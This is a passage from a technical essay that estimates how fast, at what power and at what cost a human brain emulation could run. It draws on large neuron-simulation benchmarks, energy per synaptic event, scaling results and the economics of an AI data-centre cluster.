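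The time step makes a bigger difference. The Digital Twin Brain advances its neurons 1 millisecond at a time, ten times the step that the microcircuit needed for accurate results. If the 53 seconds go mainly into work repeated at every step, a step of 0.1 milliseconds would raise them to 530 and lower the speed to about 0.002, close to the K computer's result. In a 2024 account of the project, Lu and colleagues compared steps of 1 millisecond and 0.001 milliseconds in a test network. The voltages differed by about 5% over one second of brain time, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. The team considered this acceptable for matching brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds.

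Network latency hardly matters at these speeds. Each millisecond of brain time takes 65 milliseconds to compute, tens of thousands of times longer than a message takes to travel one hop. Lu and colleagues attribute the slowness to memory access, limited bandwidth and uneven loads. All the GPUs wait for the slowest one, which in one test took about 1.6 times as long as the average.

#### CerebroSim

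Feng and colleagues simulated twice as many synapses. They report a computing time of 2,867 to 2,930 seconds and a sustained rate of 24.44 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), but not how much brain time the run covered, so these figures do not give a speed factor.

The time step was probably close to 0.1 milliseconds. With steps of that length, the average delay of 75.7 steps would be 7.6 milliseconds, which is reasonable for signals between brain regions. With steps of 1 millisecond, it would be 76 milliseconds, which is too long.

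The operation rate is a much weaker guide to the speed. If one second of brain time took 10¹⁹ operations, as in the 2025 estimate, 24.44 petaFLOP/s would give a speed of 0.0024. If it took 4.4 × 10¹⁵, the number calculated earlier for point neurons and event-driven synapses, the speed would be 5.6. The second speed is probably much too high, because the program also computes random background input for every neuron. CerebroSim shows that a machine can hold and run a network of this size, but it isn't evidence for any particular speed.

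#### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

A 2025 simulation of mouse cortex had far fewer neurons but modelled them in much more detail. It had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told the technology news site GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments. The Fugaku supercomputer took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, a speed of at least 0.03 times real time.

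This is twice as fast as the Digital Twin Brain, but each node simulated only about 60 neurons. Feng and colleagues report that the run used 145,728 nodes and estimate that it performed 7.31 petaFLOP/s. Over the 32 seconds needed to simulate one second of brain time, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 26 billion per neuron. At the same number of operations per neuron, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second of brain time.

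That result is useful because it comes from a working program. It is about a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10²² for a brain simulated in electrical compartments, and more than 200 times the 2025 estimate. It may be too high for a human brain, because around 80% of human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are very small and need fewer compartments. Counting only the roughly 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives about 4 × 10²⁰. At CerebroSim's sustained rate, each second of brain time would take about 5 hours to compute for the cortex alone and about 25 hours for the whole brain.

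### What the models leave out

None of these simulations is an emulation, and most of what they lack would make them slower.

The Digital Twin Brain comes closest to modelling a particular person. Lu and colleagues scanned a member of their team and used the scans to set the number of neurons in each small block of brain and the chance of a connection between blocks. But they drew the individual connections and their weights at random, and the model leaves out learning at synapses and individual delays for spikes. They list these omissions, and estimate from their tests that ten times as many synapses would require about nine times as much hardware.

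They judged the model by comparing it with brain scans. They first adjusted it to fit scan signals from the person at rest, after which the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93. For a picture-viewing task, they fed the model input derived from the person's visual cortex. The correlation was about 0.98 in that region but averaged only 0.53 across the brain. A model could pass such a test without containing any of the person's memories, because each measured point averages the activity of a great many neurons.

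CerebroSim's wiring is statistical too. Its developers compared firing patterns under normal and epileptic conditions, but did not try to reproduce a person's behaviour. The mouse model has realistically branching neurons, but it covers only the cortex. Its developers built it from databases of cell types and connections rather than from a synapse-by-synapse scan of one mouse. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side of the project, called it "only the first step".

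Even the microcircuit is held to a looser standard of accuracy than an emulation would be. A run counts as correct if the firing rates, the irregularity of firing and the correlations between neurons match reference data. Senk and colleagues note that the correlations stay the same even if a programmer replaces the different synaptic weights in a group with their average. In an emulation, the differences between those weights would hold the person's memories. Senk and colleagues expect learning to lengthen run times even for the microcircuit, and consider studying learning in larger models still out of reach.

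In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the Digital Twin Brain, Wang and Aimone (2024) point out that communication between synapses dominates today's large simulations, but that learning and realistic dendrites could eventually make neurons the part that needs more computation. They also want simulations to run much faster than real time, because many brain diseases develop over weeks or months. The brain-size runs have been very short. Lu and colleagues collected their timings during four seconds of brain time, which took a few minutes to compute.

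### How much of the peak speed a simulation uses

A computer's peak speed assumes that all its arithmetic units are busy all the time. CerebroSim used 18,432 nodes with a peak of 120.6 teraFLOP/s each, or about 2,220 petaFLOP/s in total. It sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, which is 1.1% of that peak. The mouse simulation reached at most about 2% of the peak speed of the part of Fugaku it used.

Even on 144 nodes, CerebroSim sustained 0.21 petaFLOP/s, 1.2% of the nodes' peak. Most of the loss occurs inside each node, where the processors wait for data from memory, rather than in communication between nodes.

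By a rough calculation, reading from memory keeps a LineShine node well below its peak speed. The node can do about 15 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its fast memory. If delivering a spike to a synapse means reading ten bytes and doing ten operations, the node does one operation per byte, so it can use at most a fifteenth of its peak speed, or about 7%. Reading synapses from scattered places in memory, or from the slower memory, lowers that share further.

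GPUs have the same problem. The Digital Twin Brain's GPUs each had a peak of about 9 teraFLOP/s, but Lu and colleagues measured only 0.05 teraFLOP/s while the GPUs updated the voltages, and 0.002 to 0.005 while they added up the incoming spikes. A GPU reads memory fastest when neighbouring units read neighbouring values, but the spikes arrive from too many different neurons for this to happen.

Estimates based on peak processor speed can be badly wrong. For the Digital Twin Brain at 7 spikes per second, the formula for operations with point neurons and event-driven synapses gives about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second of simulated brain time. Its GPUs had a combined peak of 126 petaFLOP/s, which would imply a speed of about 34 times human speed. The simulation ran at 0.015 times human speed, more than 2,000 times slower than that estimate. Its neurons are more elaborate than the formula assumes,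 which explains some of the gap, but most of it must come from memory access, waiting and communication.

The example in the previous section needs the same correction, because it assumed that each node delivers 10¹⁴ operations per second. CerebroSim's nodes sustained about 1.3 × 10¹², roughly a 75th of that. At that rate, an emulation needing 10¹⁹ operations per second of brain time would take about 7.5 million nodes to reach human speed, not 100,000. All 22,680 nodes of LineShine would run it at about 0.003 of human speed, compared with 0.27 at their peak rate. The latency ceiling would still be 100, but getting equally close to it would take 75 times as many nodes.

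The 1% figure is still only a guide, because the share of peak speed depends on the program. A time-driven program might reach several per cent of the peak because it reads its synapses in order. But it also does thousands of times more synapse updates than an event-driven program, so it could easily take longer to finish. Measured clock time is therefore a better basis for a forecast than either the operation count or the share of peak alone.

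Peak speed is more useful for comparing chips that run similar models. In tests with small networks, Lu and colleagues found that their program ran about ten times as fast on one GPU as NEST did on one CPU, close to the ratio of the chips' peak speeds.

Wang and Aimone instead used peak speed to estimate how large a model a computer could run. By their count, the Digital Twin Brain had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, and it used a computer with roughly a tenth of the peak speed of an exascale machine (10¹⁸ FLOP/s). They concluded that the largest computers are in the right range for modelling every synapse. CerebroSim has since supported their conclusion about size by simulating twice as many synapses on an exascale machine. But the Digital Twin Brain run they used was 65 times slower than real time, so reaching human speed as well would take much more hardware.

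### Why weak scaling says little about speed

Developers of large simulations often report weak scaling, in which the size of the model and the number of processors increase together and the clock time ideally stays the same. When CerebroSim was scaled from 144 to 18,432 nodes, its efficiency was still 91% for the simulation itself and 77% including start-up and shutdown. Start-up time would matter little for an emulation that ran for months.

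A weak-scaling efficiency of 91% means that a model 128 times larger, on 128 times as many nodes, ran at 91% of the small model's speed. If the small model ran a hundred times slower than real time, the large one ran about 110 times slower. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that operates Fugaku, likewise cites weak scaling as evidence that its MONET simulator makes large brain simulations feasible. MONET has run 45 billion neurons with 35 trillion synapses. Good weak scaling supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show whether extra nodes would make the same brain run faster.

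Good weak scaling can hide a communication problem. Suppose each node computes for 1,000 microseconds per interval, and communication adds 10 microseconds on a small machine and 100 when the machine and the model are both a hundred times larger. The interval lengthens from 1,010 to 1,100 microseconds, so the weak-scaling efficiency is 92%. If the operator then spreads the larger model over another hundred times as many nodes, computing falls to 10 microseconds but communication still takes at least 100, so the emulation becomes at most ten times faster.

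The Digital Twin Brain's scaling tests used models smaller than the full brain. In the weak-scaling test, which kept 15 million neurons on each GPU, communication and computing time both rose as the number of GPUs increased from 20 to 1,000. Computing time rose because a larger machine is more likely to include an overloaded GPU. Lu and colleagues tested strong scaling on a cortex model with 1.5 billion neurons, less than 2% of the number in the full brain. Its computing time fell nearly in proportion as they added GPUs, but this result is weak evidence about communication among 14,012 GPUs.

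CerebroSim provides the only strong-scaling result here for a model with as many neurons as a human brain.

| Part of the brain | Increase in nodes | Efficiency | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 576 to 9,216 (16 times) | 90% | 14.4 times |
| Half | 2,304 to 9,216 (4 times) | 93% | 3.7 times |
| Half | 2,304 to 18,432 (8 times) | 71% | 5.7 times |
| Whole | 4,608 to 18,432 (4 times) | 94% | 3.8 times |

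The whole-brain result is good evidence that adding nodes can speed up a model of this size, but only over a fourfold range. The model needed the memory of at least 4,608 nodes, and LineShine has only 22,680. The half-brain results suggest that adding nodes beyond that range might help less. The last doubling, from 9,216 to 18,432 nodes, raised the speed only about 1.5 times, because the nodes could no longer finish communicating while they computed.

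At that point each node still had about 2.3 million neurons, nearly 60 times as many as in the two-node microcircuit run. So on a large machine, the gains from adding nodes can start to shrink while each node still has millions of neurons to simulate. A whole brain at the same load per node would need about 37,000 nodes, 1.6 times as many as LineShine has.

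## How much electricity a given speed needs

Every node an operator adds for speed also draws power. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists LineShine's power draw as 42.2 megawatts, or about 1.9 kilowatts for each of its 22,680 nodes. A machine with 37,000 such nodes would draw about 69 megawatts.

If the energy a computer uses per synaptic event is known, the power an emulation needs is:

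power = synapses × events per synapse per second × energy per event × speed factor

The number of synapses multiplied by their event rate gives the number of events in one second of brain time. Multiplying that by the energy per event gives the joules needed to compute that second. At a speed of 10, the computer uses ten times as many joules in each second of clock time as at a speed of 1, so it draws ten times as many watts (one watt is one joule per second). A slower emulation draws less power but uses the same energy for each thought, if the energy per event is the same.

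### Energy per synaptic event

Senk and colleagues define the energy per synaptic event as all the electricity a computer draws from the wall socket during a simulation, including for its communication equipment, divided by the number of synaptic events. In *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, van Albada and colleagues (2018) ran the cortical microcircuit model on six SpiNNaker boards that drew 277 watts. The run took 200 seconds to simulate ten seconds of brain time, which included about 9.6 billion synaptic events. It used 55,400 joules, or about 5.8 microjoules (millionths of a joule) per event.

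Only part of that energy is used to deliver spikes; the rest is used to update neurons and keep the machine switched on. In the SpiNNaker run, the network switch, fans and power supply used half the total. Earlier studies of smaller or simpler models on the same chip measured only 0.02 and 0.11 microjoules per event. Van Albada and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the microcircuit's shorter time steps and denser wiring, and to their software spreading the model thinly over the boards, so that the fixed power was divided among fewer events.

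A computer that finishes sooner also uses less standby energy. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) describes the later real-time run on SpiNNaker, which used only about 0.6 microjoules per event. The table shows the power that an emulation of a human brain with 100 trillion synapses would need at human speed, calculated from measurements collected by Senk and colleagues. The last column uses the microcircuit's own rate of 3.2 events per synapse per second.

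| Year | Hardware | Microjoules per event | Power at 1 event per second | Power at 3.2 events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 CPU nodes | 9.9 | 990 MW | 3,200 MW |
| 2018 | 1 GPU (Tesla V100) | 0.47 | 47 MW | 150 MW |
| 2019 | 12 SpiNNaker boards | 0.60 | 60 MW | 190 MW |
| 2022 | 1 CPU node | 0.33 | 33 MW | 106 MW |
| 2023 | 1 GPU (RTX 4090) | 0.074 | 7.4 MW | 24 MW |
| 2023 | 35 FPGA boards | 0.048 | 4.8 MW | 15 MW |
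| Projection | Faster FPGA-type machine | 0.01 | 1 MW | 3.2 MW |

At a hundred times human speed, the 2023 FPGA figure gives 480 megawatts for one event per second and about 1,500 for 3.2.

The projection of 0.01 microjoules per event assumes that future hardware of the same type will run the microcircuit at 100 times real time instead of 20, while drawing about the same power. BrainScaleS, the analogue system, already uses 0.012 microjoules per event, but only for a reduced version of the model. Such projections can be far too optimistic. In 2018 van Albada and colleagues expected that better software would let half a SpiNNaker board run the microcircuit in real time, using 0.03 microjoules per event. The real-time run a year later used 12 boards and 20 times as much energy per event.

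Even the projected figure is far above what a brain uses. Van Albada and colleagues estimated the energy per event in the human cortex from its power, about 0.15 watts for every 200 million neurons, with 10,000 synapses per neuron. This gives 19 femtojoules per event (a femtojoule is a billionth of a microjoule) if each neuron fires four times a second, or about 760 if most neurons are nearly silent and the average is 0.1 spikes per second. The best measured hardware therefore uses 63,000 to 2.5 million times as much energy per event as the cortex.

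### How the firing rate affects the estimate

The rate of synaptic events in a human brain is uncertain. AI Impacts' range of 18 to 640 trillion per second would require 0.9 to 31 megawatts, using the 2023 FPGA figure.

The low estimate of 4.8 megawatts is probably too low, because the formula treats energy per event as constant. When neurons fire less often, the fixed power and the energy used to update every neuron at every step are spread over fewer events, so each event takes more energy. In the Digital Twin Brain, a fourfold rise in the firing rate made the run only 1.8 times as long, so if the GPUs drew constant power, the energy per event fell by more than half. The table's 15-megawatt estimate is more reliable because it uses the firing rate at which the energy was measured.

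### What the small circuit leaves out

All these figures are scaled up from a single microcircuit. A human brain has about 330,000 times as many synapses. A machine built from that many copies of the FPGA cluster would have nearly 12 million boards and run at 20 times human speed on about 310 megawatts, but the copies would not be connected to each other. Van Albada and colleagues note that the microcircuit includes only about half of the synapses its neurons would have in a brain. The others bring signals from farther away, and the model replaces those signals with a constant current or random spikes.

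Communication over longer distances takes more energy. According to Rhodes and colleagues, communication dominates the running time of large spiking networks on conventional computers and grows faster than the networks themselves. They also doubt that the energy measured on a single GPU would hold for a model that needs several. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of brains and computers, estimates that ordinary wire takes about 100 femtojoules to carry one bit one millimetre. At that rate, sending a 64-bit message through 7.5 metres of wire would use as much energy as the FPGA cluster uses for one synaptic event. Optical cables need much less energy over long distances, and one message can serve many synapses on the same processor, so the extra energy depends heavily on the design.

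The Digital Twin Brain gives a rough check at full size. Assuming each GPU and its share of the node drew 400 watts, the machine drew 5.6 megawatts. Lu and colleagues needed 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain time at 7 spikes per second, so human speed would take about 360 megawatts at the same efficiency. At 0.048 microjoules per event, the formula gives only 16 megawatts for the same number of events. Less efficient chips explain much of this gap, because a 2018 GPU running the microcircuit used about ten times as much energy per event as the FPGA cluster. That leaves roughly a factor of two for communication and uneven loads, even though the whole-brain model used time steps ten times longer.

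Simulating learning would raise the power needed further. Van Albada and colleagues report that on SpiNNaker, a simple rule for changing synapses cuts the number of neurons a core can handle by a factor of 7, or 2.5 if the work is arranged better. If the FPGA hardware had to grow by the same factors, its power use would rise from 15 megawatts to roughly 40 to 110 megawatts.

### Power for more detailed neurons

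The simulation of mouse cortex on Fugaku shows how much more power detailed neurons could need. TOP500 lists Fugaku at 29.9 megawatts. The simulation used 145,728 of its 158,976 nodes, so its share of the power was about 27.4 megawatts. Each second of brain time took 32 seconds to simulate, which used about 880 million joules, or 0.034 joules for each of the model's 26 billion synapses. At that rate, a human brain with 100 trillion synapses would need 3.4 terawatts (million megawatts) to run at human speed, roughly the average output of all the world's power stations.

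Scaling by neurons instead of synapses gives about 8 terawatts, or 1.6 terawatts for the cortex alone. All three figures may be somewhat high because they are based on the longest time the simulation took, 32 seconds, and on Fugaku's listed power, which comes from a benchmark that keeps its processors busier than the simulation does.

The synapse-based estimate is about 220,000 times the 15 megawatts estimated from the FPGA cluster, almost entirely because the mouse simulation is more detailed. It modeled each neuron as hundreds of compartments and performed about 9 million operations per synapse for each second of brain time. The microcircuit needs only about 42, counting four operations per neuron at each step and ten per synaptic event. By this rough count, the two machines were about equally efficient, each performing about 270 million useful operations per joule.

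Newer hardware would help, but probably not enough. On Linpack, the benchmark behind the main supercomputer ranking, El Capitan in California performs 60.9 billion operations per joule, about four times as many as Fugaku. If the mouse simulation gained as much, the human figure would fall to about 0.8 terawatts. But Linpack does dense arithmetic, whereas a brain simulation spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. On HPCG, a benchmark with more scattered memory access, LineShine reaches only 22 petaFLOP/s, 1% of its Linpack result. That is close to the 24.4 petaFLOP/s that Feng and colleagues measured for CerebroSim.

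CerebroSim also gives an estimate for an intermediate level of detail. Its 18,432 nodes would draw about 34 megawatts at LineShine's listed power, so it would perform 0.7 billion operations per joule. At that efficiency, an emulation that needs 10¹⁹ operations per second of brain time, the 2025 estimate, would draw about 14 gigawatts at human speed.

### Buying speed with more chips

An operator can make an emulation faster by adding chips or raising the clock rate. Adding chips keeps the energy per event the same only while all the chips are busy, because an idle chip still draws power.

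The CPU runs of the microcircuit show the effect. The power in the table below follows from the measured speed and energy.

| Year | Nodes | Speed factor | Power | Microjoules per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 0.22 | 1.2 kW | 5.8 |
| 2018 | 12 | 0.41 | 3.9 kW | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.47 kW | 0.33 |
| 2022 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.87 kW | 0.48 |

Going from 3 nodes to 12 multiplied the power by 3.2 but the speed by only 1.9, so each event took 71% more energy. In the newer runs, adding a second node raised the energy per event by 45%.

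A larger machine sometimes uses less energy than a smaller one to run the same simulation. In 2018, van Albada and colleagues found that two nodes used less energy than one when they counted only the nodes, because the shorter run saved more energy than the second node's standby power added. When they included the network switch, which draws up to 226 watts however many nodes are in use, the most efficient number rose to three. An emulation needs thousands of nodes just to hold its data, so it may be most efficient well above its lowest possible speed.

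CerebroSim's half-brain test showed the same loss of efficiency. Using eight times as many nodes made the simulation only 5.7 times as fast. If every node drew constant power, the energy per event rose by about 40%.

As speed approaches the latency ceiling, the number of nodes needed rises steeply, and power rises in proportion. The estimate of 480 megawatts for 100 times human speed therefore holds only if the ceiling is far above 100 times. If the ceiling were 200 times human speed, the emulation would need twice as many nodes and 960 megawatts.

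### Buying speed with a higher clock rate

A processor's circuits store a little charge and release it again as they switch. The energy of each switch is proportional to the square of the voltage, *V*, so the power that goes into switching follows

power ∝ V² × f

where *f* is the clock rate. If the voltage stayed the same, doubling the clock rate would only double the power. But transistors switch faster only at a higher voltage. In a common approximation, the highest usable clock rate is proportional to (V − V₀)²/V, where V₀ is the voltage at which a transistor begins to conduct. *Brain Efficiency* gives 1 volt for V and perhaps 0.5 for V₀ as typical values.

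With those values, doubling the clock rate takes about 1.31 volts and 3.4 times the power. Quadrupling it takes 1.87 volts and 14 times the power, which would overheat or damage an ordinary chip. Four times as many chips at the original clock rate would draw only four times the power.

By the same arithmetic, many slow chips use less electricity than a few fast ones doing the same work. At half the clock rate, a chip needs only 0.82 volts and a third of the power, so two of them do the work of one full-speed chip with about two-thirds of the electricity. The saving is limited because chips leak current even when they are not switching, and the operator has to buy more of them. Large machines already use modest clock rates, such as 1.55 gigahertz for LineShine's processors and 2.2 gigahertz for Fugaku's.

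A higher clock rate is more useful near the latency ceiling, where extra nodes add little speed. It shortens computing time and some of the software overhead without adding processors that have to exchange spikes. It does not make messages cross the network faster, and it does little to shorten the time a processor waits for main memory.

### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the building has to remove. When van Albada and colleagues measured the energy per event, they included the fans inside the machines but not the cooling of the room. Data-centre operators account for this extra power with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, the power of the whole site divided by the power of its computers. At a ratio of 1.2, an emulation whose computers use 480 megawatts would need a site with 576 megawatts.

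Liquid carries heat away better than air, so large machines increasingly pump it directly past the chips. News in the Channel's *Now 6 of the Top 10 World's Supercomputers have HPE-built Systems* repeats a claim by the manufacturer HPE that its fanless liquid cooling reduces cooling power by up to 90%. If air cooling added 20 megawatts to every 100 megawatts of computing, a 90% reduction would leave 2. Better cooling can save at most the electricity used for cooling, which is much smaller than the differences between models.

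Heat also limits how compact a fast emulation can be. *Brain Efficiency* starts from a brain that gives off 10 watts through a surface of 0.01 square metres. A machine of the same size and efficiency that ran 1,000 times faster would give off 10 kilowatts and would have to shed about as much heat per square centimetre as a GPU. At a million times human speed, it would give off 10 megawatts and, without extraordinary cooling, become hotter than the surface of the sun. Reaching Hanson's estimate of a million-fold speedup would therefore take a larger machine or hardware much more efficient than the brain.

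Today's hardware has to spread out much sooner. At about 100 watts per square centimetre, 480 megawatts would need 480 square metres of chip surface, plus room for pipes, power supplies and memory. Spreading out requires longer cables, which lowers the maximum speed that latency allows.

### What 30 megawatts or a gigawatt could run

Thirty megawatts is close to the power of El Capitan (29.7 megawatts) and Fugaku (29.9). TOP500 lists Frontier at 24.6 megawatts and Aurora at 38.7. The top ten did not change in the November 2026 edition. A gigawatt is about 24 times LineShine's power and similar to that of the largest data centres AI companies are building.

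Dividing the available power by the power needed at human speed gives the highest speed the electricity could support. The table ignores cooling and the latency ceiling, and assumes the operator could build a large enough machine at the same efficiency. TOP500's energy-efficiency ranking, *Green500 June 2026* (2026), notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly as systems get larger.

| Basis of the estimate | Power at human speed | Speed on 30 MW | Speed on 1 GW |
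|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA cluster, 1 event per synapse per second | 4.8 MW | 6 | 210 |
| FPGA cluster, 3.2 events per synapse per second | 15 MW | 2 | 65 |
| Digital Twin Brain, 47.8 trillion synapses, assumed 400 W per GPU | 360 MW | 0.08 | 2.7 |
| 10¹⁹ operations per second of brain time, at CerebroSim's efficiency | 14 GW | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| Mouse-cortex level of detail on Fugaku | 3.4 TW | 0.000009 | 0.0003 |

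The FPGA rows describe machines that nobody has built. At about 26 watts per board, 30 megawatts would power more than a million boards, and a gigawatt nearly 40 million. The rows' figures hold only if point neurons without learning are enough to reproduce a person, and they include no energy for signals between distant parts of the brain.

If a first-generation emulation needs 10¹⁹ operations to simulate each second of brain time and runs no more efficiently than CerebroSim, a gigawatt would run it at about a fourteenth of human speed, and a ten-minute conversation would take more than two hours. An emulation as detailed as the mouse model, running at Fugaku's efficiency, would take almost an hour to compute one second of thought on the same gigawatt.

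## What the available chips and money allow

The tightest limit sets an emulation's maximum speed, whether that limit is arithmetic, memory bandwidth, communication, electricity or money. An operator is most likely to find enough of all of these together in a large AI data centre, so this estimate uses a real one as its example.

### A cluster built for AI

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes three stages of construction: 110,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, then 110,000 of the newer GB300, then at least 220,000 more GB300s. The total is at least 440,000 chips, with a capital cost of $35.8 billion and 946 megawatts of power for the computing hardware. Colossus 2 ranks second in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026),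 behind a site in New Carlisle with 1,037 megawatts. The chip counts come from SpaceX's stock-market filing. The power figure is an estimate, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The table combines these figures with NVIDIA's published specifications for the GB300 and GB200. Power and cost per chip are each chip's share of the totals for the whole site.

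| | One GB300 chip | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic (32-bit) | about 80 teraFLOP/s | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Fast memory | 278 gigabytes | 112 petabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes per second | 3.5 million terabytes per second |
| Power | 2.15 kilowatts | 946 megawatts |
| Cost | $81,000 | $35.8 billion |

Epoch AI also lists the cluster at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, about 60 times the arithmetic figure in the table. That number counts 8-bit operations in the chips' tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. Running an AI model consists mostly of such multiplications. A brain simulation mostly solves separate equations for each neuron and looks up synapse data scattered across memory, so it has to use the chips' ordinary arithmetic units.

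The same caution applies to a 2025 comparison by Zanichelli and colleagues, who judged a human emulation to be within reach of the first Colossus cluster, whose 100,000 H100 chips could in theory exceed 100 exaFLOP/s. Without using their tensor cores, those chips together peak at about 6.7 exaFLOP/s, less than half of the 14 exaFLOP/s that the team's five-compartment model needs with 170 trillion synapses.

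### How fast it could run one brain

The simple model has point neurons and updates synapses only when spikes arrive, which takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second of brain time. The moderately detailed model has five-compartment neurons and synapses that weaken temporarily with use. With 100 trillion synapses, it takes about 10¹⁹ operations per second of brain time if the program updates every synapse at every step, or about 5.2 × 10¹⁷ if it updates them only when spikes arrive. Calculating how far a synapse has recovered since its last spike takes perhaps 100 operations per spike instead of 10, but that adds only 2% to the total.

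All the figures in the table are speed factors. The memory-traffic limit assumes that the program reads 10 bytes per synapse in the simple model and 30 in the detailed one. The latency limit assumes a shortest delay of 0.1 milliseconds and three network hops of 1 microsecond each.

| Limit | Simple model | Detailed, updated on spikes | Detailed, updated every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at peak | 8,000 | 67 | 3.5 |
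| Memory bandwidth at peak | 3,500 | 1,200 | 0.12 |
| Latency | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| **Speed at peak** | **33** | **22** | **0.12** |
| Arithmetic at 1% of peak | 80 | 0.67 | 0.035 |
| **Speed at 1% of peak** | **23** | **0.66** | **0.035** |

The speeds in bold are sometimes lower than the smallest limit above them because the time spent computing and the time spent sending messages add up. A program that computed and sent messages at the same time could come closer to that limit.

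Updating every synapse at every step is a poor choice on this machine because memory would limit the emulation to a ninth of human speed. The chips could do the arithmetic at 3.5 times human speed, but they would have to read 3 × 10¹⁹ bytes for each second of brain time, nine times what their memory can deliver in a second.

Communication limits the simple model to a much lower speed than arithmetic does. Ordinary GPU software would slow it further, because launching four kernels per time step takes at least 10 microseconds. With that delay, the simple model at 1% of peak would run at about 7 times human speed.

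Network bandwidth could also limit the speed. If every chip had the GB300's connection of 800 gigabits per second, the cluster could receive 44,000 terabytes per second. In the worst case, where each spike is sent separately to every synapse, that is enough for 55 times human speed if spikes take one hop through the network and 18 times if they take three. The operator could reduce the traffic by sending each spike once to a rack of 72 chips and distributing it over the rack's internal links, which carry 130 terabytes per second.

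Electricity doesn't limit the speed further, because the site already has enough to run all its chips. It also provides a way to check the simple model. At the energy per synaptic event measured on the best single GPU, emulating a human brain at human speed would take 24 megawatts, so the site's 946 megawatts would support about 39 times human speed.

#### What share of the peak to expect

Feng and colleagues achieved the 1% share with CerebroSim. The only GPU run with as many neurons as a human brain, the Digital Twin Brain, achieved a much smaller share. Colossus 2 has about 280 times the peak arithmetic of the machine that ran it. If speed rose in proportion, the simulation would run on Colossus 2 at about 5 times human speed with one spike per neuron per second. With time steps of 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1, it would run at about 0.6 times human speed.

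Even those speeds assume that the work divides well among 31 times as many chips. Each chip would have about 195,000 neurons. CerebroSim's gains from extra nodes began to shrink when each node still had 12 times as many. For the simple model, a speed between 0.6 and 7 is therefore easier to defend than 23.

The detailed model might use more than 1% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, because its neurons need 150 times as much arithmetic as point neurons and the changing state of 195,000 of them takes about 16 megabytes, which fits in a chip's cache. At 10% of peak, the model would run at 5 to 6 times human speed. Nobody has measured such a program at this scale, so 0.66 times human speed is the safer estimate.

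Emulations with more biological detail would run far below human speed on the available hardware. At the level of detail of the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, a human brain would take about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations for each second of brain time. Colossus 2 would run it at 1.6% of human speed if it sustained its peak processing rate. At 1% of that rate, it would need almost two hours to simulate each second of brain time.

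### The cost of one subjective hour

A subjective hour is one hour of experience for the emulated person. Its cost depends on what an hour of chip time costs and how many chip-hours the emulation uses.

AI hardware generally lasts several years, but the exact figure is controversial, according to the documentation for Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments. Over five years of continuous use, $81,000 per chip comes to $1.86 an hour. Electricity adds about $0.24, assuming $80 per megawatt-hour and 40% extra for cooling and other losses. The total is $2.10 per chip-hour, excluding staff, repairs and interest. If the chips lasted only three years, the total would be about $3.30.

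At 1% of peak performance, the simple model needs about 5,500 chips to run an emulation in real time. Doubling the speed takes twice as many chips, which cost twice as much per clock hour but produce twice as many subjective hours, so the cost per subjective hour hardly changes. The next table adds two limits to this model. Latency caps the speed at 33 times real time, and holding a petabyte of synapses takes at least 3,600 chips at any speed.

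| Speed factor | Chips | Cost per clock hour | Cost per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,600 | $7,600 | $760,000 |
| 0.1 | 3,600 | $7,600 | $76,000 |
| 1 | 5,700 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 3 | 18,000 | $38,000 | $13,000 |
| 10 | 79,000 | $166,000 | $17,000 |
| 20 | 279,000 | $586,000 | $29,000 |

Running an emulation at ten times human speed costs fourteen times as much per clock hour as running it at human speed, but only about 40% more per hour of thought. An operator who can afford human speed may still be unable to afford the faster speed, because all the hardware has to be in place at once. At ten times human speed, the chips and their share of the site would cost about $6.4 billion.

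If software reaches only 1% of the chips' peak performance, running the detailed model at human speed takes about 650,000 chips and costs nearly $1.4 million per subjective hour. At full efficiency, 6,500 chips could do the arithmetic, but storing the model's 3 petabytes of synapse data would still take about 10,800 chips, which would cost about $23,000 an hour. The price of an emulation is therefore uncertain mostly because of software efficiency and the detail the model needs, and much less because of chip prices.

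A research institute might manage a budget of $600 million, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate is the cost of a typical leading supercomputer. That would buy about 7,400 chips at Colossus 2's cost per chip. Running at 1% of peak performance, those chips could run the simple model at about 1.3 times human speed, but they would not have enough fast memory to hold the detailed model.

*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) based an older estimate on communication instead of arithmetic. It compared the rate of synaptic events in the brain with the rate at which supercomputers can follow links in a large network. Matching the brain on this measure would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at the prices of the time. The simple model's $12,000 an hour, more than a decade later, is within that range, but Grace priced only communication capacity, and a working emulation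 also has to use that capacity efficiently.

### One fast emulation or a hundred slow ones

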